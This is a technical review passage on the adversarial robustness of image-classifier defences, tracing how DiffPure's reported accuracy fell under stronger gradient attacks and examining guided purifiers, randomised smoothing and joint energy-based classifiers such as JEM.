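DiffPure, the purifier that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a complete diffusion model. Such a model defines a process that gradually turns a photograph into pure noise as a time t runs from 0 to 1. Its network learns the score at every noise level by denoising and takes t as an extra input. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. DiffPure starts from the incoming image and goes only part of the way:

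1. Add the noise for a chosen time t* in a single operation, x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps, each using the score for the current noise level.
3. Classify the result.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against l-infinity attacks, or 100 of the usual 1,000 steps. At this setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 relative to the image, on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

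Like the number of Langevin steps, t* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and that their bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one grows with t*. In their tests, natural accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The first proof gives little reassurance about any particular image, because a full-budget perturbation still stands out from DiffPure's noise by about ten standard deviations, by the calculation used for the previous purifier.

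A denoising step of length h resembles a Langevin step:

x ← x + (βh/2) · ( x + 2 s(x, t) ) + √(βh) · ξ

β sets how fast the process adds noise at time t, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Setting τ² = βh makes the random term the same as in a Langevin step with step size τ. The score, however, counts twice as much, and the image grows slightly to undo the shrinking by √α. In a Langevin chain that has settled down, the score removes noise as fast as each step adds it, so the noise level stays constant. In DiffPure, the stronger score term removes noise faster than the steps add it. The purifier therefore passes from high noise, where the score reflects the broad content of the picture, to low noise, where it restores detail.

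Nie and colleagues compared this process with two alternatives that use the same trained network. All three figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the attack they used for DiffPure.

| Sampling method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling with the score for clean images | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Many noise levels, no fresh noise while denoising | 90.8% | 39.9% |
| Many noise levels, fresh noise at each step (DiffPure) | 89.0% | 70.6% |

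They attribute the poor Langevin result to using the score at only one noise level, but the middle row uses many and its robust accuracy is barely higher. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from adding fresh noise during denoising, which can make an image harder to attack or just make its gradients harder to compute.

Later results suggest that the advantage of adding noise came mostly from the gradients used in the attack. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own diffusion purifier, attacked DiffPure with full gradients. With 100 denoising steps, it measured 45.8% robust accuracy for a sampler that adds fresh noise and 41.2% for one that doesn't. That gap is 4.6 points, down from 31 in the earlier comparison, although the two comparisons did not use identical pairs of samplers.

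The comparison also gives little evidence about a properly trained energy-based purifier, because the diffusion network's score for clean images was never trained to keep a picture realistic over a long Langevin run. *Stochastic Security* designed its training to achieve this.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for using approximate gradients and tried to compute the full gradient with the adjoint method. This method recovers the images from the denoising process by running the process in reverse from the purified image, with the same noise, while solving a second equation that carries the gradient back. Because the method does not store the images, its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

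The method is exact if the steps are infinitely small, but with finite steps the recovered images drift away from the real ones, so the attacker computes gradients at images that the purifier never produced. For example, if each purification step reduces some quantity by 10%, 1 becomes 0.9. A simple reverse step adds back 10% of the current value, which gives 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 such steps, the recovered starting value is 37% of the true one.

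Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. This was more than five points above the best comparable adversarially trained classifier that used no extra data. They also reported that DiffPure resisted other kinds of perturbation much better than adversarially trained classifiers, with 55% accuracy when the attacker slightly bent the image instead of changing its colours. All of these results depend on the adjoint gradients.

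### From 70.6% to about 42%

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The attacker builds a shortened purifier this way, backpropagates through it directly, and uses the resulting gradient to attack the full purifier. Backpropagating through even 20 steps filled the memory of a 40 GB graphics card. The gradient is still approximate, but the shortened purifier behaves far more like the full one than the identity function does.

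Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against randomized purifiers. Even with surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy.

Adjoint gradients also gave misleading results in a test of another defence, SODEF. The classifier alone had 53.7% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy was only 49.3% when the attack used direct backpropagation, so SODEF had made the classifier less robust.

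*DiffAttack* (2023) attacked the full denoising process instead of a shortened version. It also added a loss to try to keep the gradient from vanishing as it passes back through the steps. The loss compares the image at several noise levels as noise is added with the image at the same levels as noise is removed. The attack maximizes the difference, which gives it a signal from the middle of the process. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.9%.

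A weakness of the extra loss is that a badly reconstructed image of a cat can still look like a cat. DiffAttack's low figure also seems to depend a good deal on how it was scored, since it rose to 61.6% when Du and colleagues rechecked the attacked images.

Wang and colleagues criticized EOT itself because gradients from different runs of the purifier can cancel. If adding a certain pattern fools half of the runs and subtracting it fools the other half, the average gradient gives the attacker no direction. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which runs a single perturbation could fool together and gives them more weight. It then backpropagates through just one representative run to save time. At a budget of 4/255, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 69.8% for PGD, and needed about a fifth as many updates to achieve most of its effect. At 8/255, average accuracy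 was 42.5%.

When the attacked images were each purified ten times, 46.3% got the correct label in some runs and a wrong one in others. Wang and colleagues emphasise that every purifier in the study had an accuracy below 30% when an image had to be labelled correctly in all ten runs.

Kassis and colleagues then found errors in the programs that earlier researchers had used to compute supposedly exact gradients. One error came from a common software library that rounds the time t during purification. A program that recomputes a step without the same rounding evaluates the network at a slightly different noise level. Other programs averaged too few runs or omitted part of the gradient in purifiers that use the original image as a guide. With these problems fixed, ten attack updates reduced DiffPure's single-run accuracy to 48.1%, compared with the 62.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported.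 With a larger classifier, accuracy by majority vote was 39.5%.

The corrected gradients also weaken the case for DiffHammer's weighting. Kassis and colleagues reran DiffHammer with their own gradient code and measured 38.3% accuracy by majority vote, only three images out of 256 fewer than with the standard attack. Against another diffusion purifier, GDMP, accuracy was almost nine points higher with the weighting than with the standard attack. Conflicting gradients may occur, but they do not seem to be what protects these purifiers.

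In 2026, Du and colleagues combined exact gradients through every step with separate scoring over 50 runs. They measured 41.8% under PGD and 42.8% under a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Source | Main change to the evaluation | DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Direct gradients through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |
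| *DiffAttack* | All steps, plus a loss on intermediate images | 46.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | More weight on runs that fail together | 42.5%, average of runs |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradient code | 48.1% in one run; 39.5% by majority of ten |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients, attacked images scored separately | 41.8%, average of 50 runs |

Almost all of the fall happened when Lee and Kim stopped using the adjoint method. The later figures differ by less than ten points and vary in their scoring, classifiers and numbers of updates, so they don't form a steady decline. *ADBM* supports the final figure, reporting 42.2% accuracy for DiffPure under the l-infinity attack in its main comparison, as Hoang and colleagues quote it. Several independent evaluations therefore put DiffPure's accuracy at roughly 40% to 45%. This is still an upper bound, but it is better supported than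 the 70.6% figure.

This accuracy is also well below that of adversarial training. Lee and Kim measured 66.0% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design, attacked with PGD. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with direct gradients. A large adversarially trained classifier had 69.0% accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 steps of noise and 53.0% with 200.

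### ImageNet

On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy fell in a similar way, though more gradually. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.9%. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% using only 20 attack updates, and DiffAttack lowered the figure to 28.1%. Du and colleagues measured 22% using exact gradients and 50 updates.

The last test covered only 100 images, so its sampling error is about four points. The images also seem to have been easier than average, since natural accuracy after purification was 77% on this sample, compared with 67.8% in the original report. The true fall is therefore unlikely to be smaller than the measured one.

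With a different classifier, Wide ResNet-50-2, Du and colleagues measured 34%, compared with 44.4% originally. DiffAttack had reported 31.3% for the same classifier, and Kassis and colleagues 29.7% by majority vote over eight runs. With 100 images, these differences are too small to show which attack is strongest.

### Why diffusion purifiers did better than the energy-based one

Du and colleagues attacked all three purifiers below on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, with the same classifier and number of runs. The l-infinity budget was 8/255 and the l2 budget was 0.5. DDPM is an earlier type of diffusion model with a fixed sequence of noise levels.

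| Purifier | Natural | BPDA, l-infinity | Exact, l-infinity | Exact, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% | 77.7% |
| DDPM purifier | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% | 68.2% |
| Smooth energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% | 41.8% |

Attacking with exact gradients instead of BPDA lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure and the energy-based purifier by almost the same amount, about 44 percentage points each. BPDA ranked the three purifiers correctly but greatly overestimated the robustness of each. A researcher who compares purifiers with BPDA may therefore choose the best one without knowing much about how robust it is.

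The experiment does not show why diffusion works better. A diffusion model may represent photographs more accurately, since its network is much larger and denoising is a more stable training method than Langevin sampling. Its better natural accuracy is consistent with this. Alternatively, DiffPure's gradients may vary more from run to run, so that averaging over 20 runs gives the attacker a poorer direction. In that case, averaging over more runs would lower the 42% further.

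The choice of training photographs matters. Du and colleagues trained DDPM purifiers on other collections to protect the CIFAR-10 classifier. With a purifier trained on CINIC-10, which includes CIFAR-10 images, the classifier kept 37.9% accuracy under attack with exact gradients. With one trained on food pictures, it kept only 7.7%, although its natural accuracy was still 82.8%. Energy-based purifiers trained on unrelated pictures had worked well in the poisoning experiments, but training on photographs in general does not seem to be enough against an adaptive attacker.

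DiffPure's remaining robustness also depends on how the attacker may change the image. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes over many neighbouring pixels. It does not set a fixed limit on the change to each colour value, but it must keep the image close to the original on a measure of visual similarity. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3% by majority vote over 128 runs. On ImageNet, it was 0% for all three classifiers tested.

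This attack is not comparable with one limited to 8/255, and a similarity measure is only a substitute for human judgement. The attack does fit the quadratic-valley example, because photographs vary a lot in their smooth patterns of light and colour, so a good model of photographs should do little to remove such a change.

### Guided and deterministic purifiers

Several later purifiers are designed to keep more of the incoming image. GDMP, for example, guides each denoising step towards that image to avoid losing the details that determine its class, but if the image has been attacked, guidance also preserves the attack. Under BPDA, guidance made hardly any difference, with accuracy near 75% in every version. When the attack used gradients through a shortened purifier, Lee and Kim measured accuracy of 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the original guidance and 6.9% with guidance based on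 structural similarity. The last version had the best natural accuracy, 93.8%.

MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. It reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the natural accuracy of most purifiers. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack in that evaluation had received no meaningful gradient, because it left out the second derivatives that guidance requires. With the correct gradient, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote over 128 runs. Only 2.7% of images were classified correctly in every run, partly because a single random error in 128 runs counts as a failure.

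Lee and Kim proposed purifying each image eight times, with little noise in the first four rounds and more in the last two. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, nine points higher than DiffPure's under the same kind of attack. Eight rounds of purification are too long to backpropagate through without checkpointing, so the attacker again backpropagated through a shortened version, which probably resembles the longer purifier less closely. The improvement therefore still needs to be tested with exact gradients.

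*ADBM*, presented in 2025, retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images into the clean originals, whereas an ordinary diffusion model learns to turn noisy photographs into clean ones. Its evaluation is one of the more convincing tests of a new purifier because it used full gradients with many runs and updates. According to the figures that Hoang and colleagues quote, ADBM had 47.7% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure, and its natural accuracy was 91.9%. The gain is real but modest, and training on attacked images gives up some of the independence from any particular attack that made purification attractive.

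In February 2026, Hoang and colleagues took the opposite approach to randomness. Their purifier, PurSAMERE, uses the same noise every time, so an attacker who knows the noise faces an ordinary deterministic classifier. It looks for an image near the incoming one that the denoising network can reconstruct well:

1. Add four fixed noise patterns to the current image, denoise the results and measure the average reconstruction error.
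2. Find the direction in which the error rises fastest, and move a short distance that way.
3. Compute the gradient there and use it to update the original position. This favours broad valleys in the error over narrow ones, which may only reflect mistakes in the network.
4. Repeat over 232 decreasing noise levels, keeping the image within an l2 distance of 2 to 3 from where it started.

For small σ, the reconstruction error is a constant plus 2σ² times the quantity that plain score matching minimises. The error is low where the score is near zero and the density curves downwards, as at a peak. Following only the score until it vanishes could end at a saddle point instead.

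With the largest search distance, PurSAMERE had 85.7% natural accuracy and 69.1% accuracy under a 20-update BPDA attack at 8/255. When the attack used 200 updates and was run on 1,000 images, accuracy was 67.9%. Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified images, which may account for part of the result.

Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's 69.1% with 39.2% for the best earlier purifier with fixed noise. According to Kassis and colleagues, the study behind the 39.2% backpropagated through the whole purifier, whereas the attack on PurSAMERE treated the purifier as the identity. Hoang and colleagues explain that PurSAMERE is hard to differentiate because it is iterative and clips its images. Neither is a serious obstacle, because clipping has a derivative almost everywhere and checkpointing has made it possible to backpropagate through 1,500 steps of an energy-based purifier,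 including second derivatives. DiffPure's score fell from 86% under BPDA to 42% under exact gradients, so PurSAMERE's 69.1% is not yet evidence that it is more robust than the earlier purifier.

### Randomised smoothing with a denoiser

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a prediction, so it does not depend on the quality of an attacker's gradients. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, but a denoiser in front of the classifier solves this without retraining it. The purifier from Yoon and colleagues has the right form, because it starts by adding noise and everything afterwards is deterministic. They give the guaranteed l2 radius as

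R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels over the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. No perturbation smaller than this can change the majority label, whatever the attacker knows. The guarantee covers only the stability of the label, which may be wrong to begin with.

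p_A has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence, and its radius depends on the number of copies. Yoon and colleagues used 100 copies of each of 100 test images. They reported more certified images than standard smoothing at σ = 0.12 and about as many at σ = 0.25. If all 100 copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 93%, which gives a radius of about 0.37 at σ = 0.25. That radius covers a change of about 1.7 steps out of 255 in every colour value. Certifying the usual l2 budget of 0.5 at the same σ would take about 300 copies that all get the same label.

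A full 8/255 perturbation has an l2 size of about 1.7. Certifying robustness to it with the same noise would require the label to stay the same in all but about two of every trillion noisy copies. More noise would increase the certified radius but destroy more of the image. Kassis and colleagues do not attack certified defences, citing the thousands of runs needed per image and the small l2 perturbations that the proofs cover.

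## Classifiers that contain their own energy function

An energy-based purifier normally works with two networks, one to clean the image and one to label it. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that a single network can do both, because a classifier's logits already define an energy. The paper's joint energy-based model, JEM, resisted attacks well in the paper's own tests, but a stronger attack left it with about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 2026 joint model is much more robust, but this comes from adversarial training, and the model does not purify images before classifying them.

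### From logits to energy

Grathwohl and colleagues treat minus the logit f(x)[y] as the energy of the image and the label y together, which gives the joint density

p(x, y) = exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z

Adding this up over all labels gives the density of the image alone. Its energy is the one that Beadini and Masi measured for attacked images:

U(x) = −log Σ exp( f(x)[y] )

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the ordinary softmax. The classifier's predictions therefore stay exactly as they were.

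For the cat picture with logits of 4, 3 and 0, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| exp(logit) | 54.6 | 20.1 | 1.0 | 75.7 |
| Probability of the label | 72% | 27% | 1% | 100% |

The energy is −log 75.7 = −4.33. If all three logits fall by 2, the sum of their exponentials drops to 10.2 and the energy rises to −2.33. This makes the image e² (about 7.4) times less probable under the model, but the label probabilities do not change, so the classifier is just as confident that the image shows a cat.

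Ordinary training ignores such shifts, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the label probabilities. The energy of an ordinary classifier is therefore a poor guide to which images are realistic. JEM training uses this spare freedom. It splits the log likelihood into two parts,

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

and fits the first with cross-entropy and the second with Langevin samples from a bank. The cost in accuracy was small. Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a common training aid, from a Wide ResNet, which left it with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With energy training added, JEM reached 92.9%.

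However, training regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues then had to restart it, lower the learning rate or take more Langevin steps per update.

### One gradient for cleaning and classifying

Sharing a network has a drawback for purification. Differentiating the energy gives

−∇U(x) = Σ p(y | x) · ∇f(x)[y]

The gradient part of a Langevin step therefore pushes each logit up in proportion to the probability the classifier gives that class. Suppose an attack on the cat picture raises the "dog" logit to 4.5. The probabilities become 37% for "cat" and 62% for "dog", so the step gives more weight to raising "dog". If the two logits have equally steep gradients and "truck" is negligible, the step increases the lead of "dog" over "cat".

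The purifier starts with a bias towards the classifier's current answer, which is wrong after a successful attack. Energy training could overcome this bias by making the "cat" logit steeper than the "dog" logit around pictures of cats. A separately trained energy function does not have this bias.

### Ten steps of refinement

*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) introduced the earlier model, IGEBM, which has a separate energy for each class. To classify an image, Du and Mordatch ran ten Langevin steps under each class's energy, keeping every pixel value within 0.03 of the input, and chose the class with the lowest final energy.

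IGEBM correctly labelled only 49.6% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Grathwohl and colleagues attribute this to its use of a separate energy for each class. Each class has its own unknown normalising constant, so we cannot tell which label is more probable from an energy of −5 for "cat" and −4 for "dog". When they trained JEM with separate class densities, its accuracy fell to 30.1%.

Du and Mordatch reported that their energy-based model, IGEBM, was more robust than a standard adversarially trained classifier at l-infinity budgets above 13/255. They attacked the class energies with 20 steps of PGD, and found that the attack was less successful when it included the model's sampling steps.

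Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with zero, one and ten Langevin steps starting from the incoming image. Their attacker differentiated through the sampling, averaged over five runs and made 40 PGD updates from each of 20 random starts. Because this took so much computation, they attacked only 300 images. JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier even with no steps, and each increase in the number of steps seemed to help. At many perturbation sizes, it still did worse than adversarial training. The researchers expected more than ten steps to help further, but the attack needed to test this would have taken too much computation.

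They also tried two gradient-free attacks. PGD was stronger than both, so they concluded that vanishing gradients were not protecting the model.

Croce and Hein (2020) found much lower accuracy at 8/255 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They attacked JEM without refinement, then tested the same adversarial images on the versions with one and ten refinement steps.

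| Langevin steps before classification | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Ten refinement steps had appeared to add 28 percentage points of robustness, but against these images they added only 3.5, even though the attacker had ignored the refinement completely. The original check with gradient-free attacks had not revealed a problem, so passing it was weak evidence that the reported figures were right.

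Grathwohl and colleagues had run a similar transfer test and found that refinement corrected most of the attacked images. Their result probably differs because of how they made those images. Their attack searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the model on each image, so the attacked images were barely across the decision boundary, and a slight movement could restore the correct label. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget has no reason to stop so close to the boundary.

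### The 2021 retest with 1,500 steps

Ten steps are very few for a purifier, so in *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues tested whether JEM and IGEBM would improve with the 1,500 steps that their own defence uses. They computed PGD perturbations at 8/255 against each classifier without its sampling. The 1,500-step results come from 1,000 test images.

| Model and images | No sampling | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
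|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, unattacked | 92.8% | 90.9% | 75.5% |
| JEM, attacked | 9.3% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| IGEBM, unattacked | 47.1% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| IGEBM, attacked | 32.2% | 36.7% | 37.5% |

The separate purifier kept 78.9% accuracy in the same test. Hill and colleagues did not run their adaptive attack on the older models, because sampling from these large networks is up to 30 times slower and the simpler attack was already effective.

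IGEBM reaches 37.5%, compared with JEM's 23.8%, but sampling contributes little to that figure. The network alone reaches 32.2%, and the gain from increasing sampling from 10 steps to 1,500 is smaller than the sampling error. To stabilise training, Du and Mordatch limited how sharply IGEBM's energy can change, which may also explain why small perturbations have a limited effect on it.

Hill and colleagues attribute JEM's failure to oversaturation in long sampling runs. JEM's settings make this likely. Its sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A proper Langevin step with that much noise would multiply the energy gradient by 0.00005, but JEM multiplies it by 1, which is 20,000 times as much. The noise is far too weak to balance the gradient, and Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler.

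Images in the training bank were almost always frogs after few steps and cars after many. The 100 generated images with the highest modelled density were all cars. A long run may therefore change an image's subject as well as its colours.

Oversaturation does not explain the whole failure. After 1,500 steps, JEM still labelled 75.5% of unattacked images correctly, so most remained classifiable. Its accuracy on attacked images was 52 points lower, while the gap for the separate purifier was five points. Most of the perturbations that fooled JEM evidently still worked after sampling. The shared gradient is a possible reason, since sampling that favours the current label will tend to preserve a wrong one. An attack on JEM's classifier is also an attack on its energy function, because the same weights define both. Purifying images with JEM and labelling them with an unrelated network would help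 to separate the two explanations, but Hill and colleagues do not report such a test.

For IGEBM, they blame the limit of 0.03 on how far sampling can move each value from the input. The limit prevents oversaturation, but it also keeps the image close to the attacked version however long sampling runs. If an attacker has changed a value by 16/255, or about 0.063, more than half of that change must remain. At 8/255, the limit is almost wide enough to undo the change completely, but sampling must still move the value in the right direction. If the samples were spread evenly over the allowed range, their average would be the attacked image.

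Hill and colleagues attribute oversaturation to the training of these models rather than their form, and suggest that convergent training might make both useful as defences. Such training would address the unstable samples but not JEM's shared gradient.

### Joint models trained on attacked images

Later researchers mostly made joint models robust by other means. Grathwohl and colleagues had pointed out that adversarial training resembles energy-based training, because both use gradient steps to create images that strongly affect the network's output, then adjust the weights to reduce that effect. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) combined the two and reported more stable training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* also tries to balance accuracy, robustness and image generation in one model.

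Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, extended this approach to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Their method, dual adversarial training, adds two losses at every update:

1. For the classifier, use ordinary adversarial training with PGD.
2. For the energy, take unrelated photographs, choose a class for each, and change the photograph step by step to lower its energy for that class. Then train the network to tell the results from real training photographs, using σ(−U(x)) as the probability that an image is real.

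Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second loss replaces both Langevin sampling and the usual likelihood gradient, and it stops energies from growing without limit. For example, if a real photograph has an energy of −5, the model assigns it a 99.3% probability of being real, and the loss pushes its energy down with only 0.7% of the usual force.

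The tradeoff is that the model does not learn a density. Yin and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, every natural image ends up with an energy of exactly zero, whether it is common or rare. Giving the cat picture zero energy means subtracting 4.33 from each logit, which yields −0.33, −1.33 and −4.33, the logarithms of the label probabilities.

Training takes little compute if an adversarially trained classifier is already available. Yin and colleagues started from a published ConvNeXt-Large classifier with 198 million weights and needed 20 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards. They evaluated the results with AutoAttack under an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l2 budget of 3.0. The l2 budget allows an average change of about 1.7 steps out of 255 in every colour value.

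| ImageNet classifier | Trained against | Natural accuracy | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | l-infinity | 78.3% | 59.4% | 33.4% |
| Joint model | l-infinity | 76.6% | 57.9% | 33.4% |
| Joint model | l2 | 75.7% | 51.9% | 56.4% |

In their main results, Yin and colleagues compare the joint model's 56.4% with the 33.4% in the first row. The gap is misleadingly large because the joint model had trained against l2 perturbations and the network in the first row against l-infinity ones. When both trained against l-infinity perturbations, the joint model was 1.5 points less robust at 4/255 and no better under l2 attacks.

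The joint model classifies an image in a single forward pass, with no Langevin steps, so its robustness comes from adversarial training rather than purification. The energy loss does not seem to add robustness. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 75.7% with adversarial training alone and 75.8% for the joint model. Giving the energy loss more weight slightly lowered robust accuracy.

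The single forward pass does make the figures more trustworthy than those for most purifiers, because AutoAttack can use the exact gradient.

The energy loss adds the ability to generate images. The l2-trained model reached an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet, compared with 44.46 for the classifier it started from. Good image generation does not by itself make a classifier robust. SADA-JEM, a refinement of JEM without adversarial training, improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 38.4 to 9.4, but Yin and colleagues list its robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 as 31.9%, below JEM's 40.5%. On ImageNet, a diffusion-based joint model had an FID of 6.05 but only 13.6% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 3.0.

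An operator could still run Langevin steps on such a model before classifying an image. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) does this with joint models, but to make their predictions depend more on an object's shape, not to remove perturbations. Yin and colleagues do not test their model as a purifier, and its energy seems poorly suited to the task. In the ideal case, the energy is the same for all natural images, so Langevin steps would move an attacked image only until it looked natural and would not favour the original class over the one the attacker chose.
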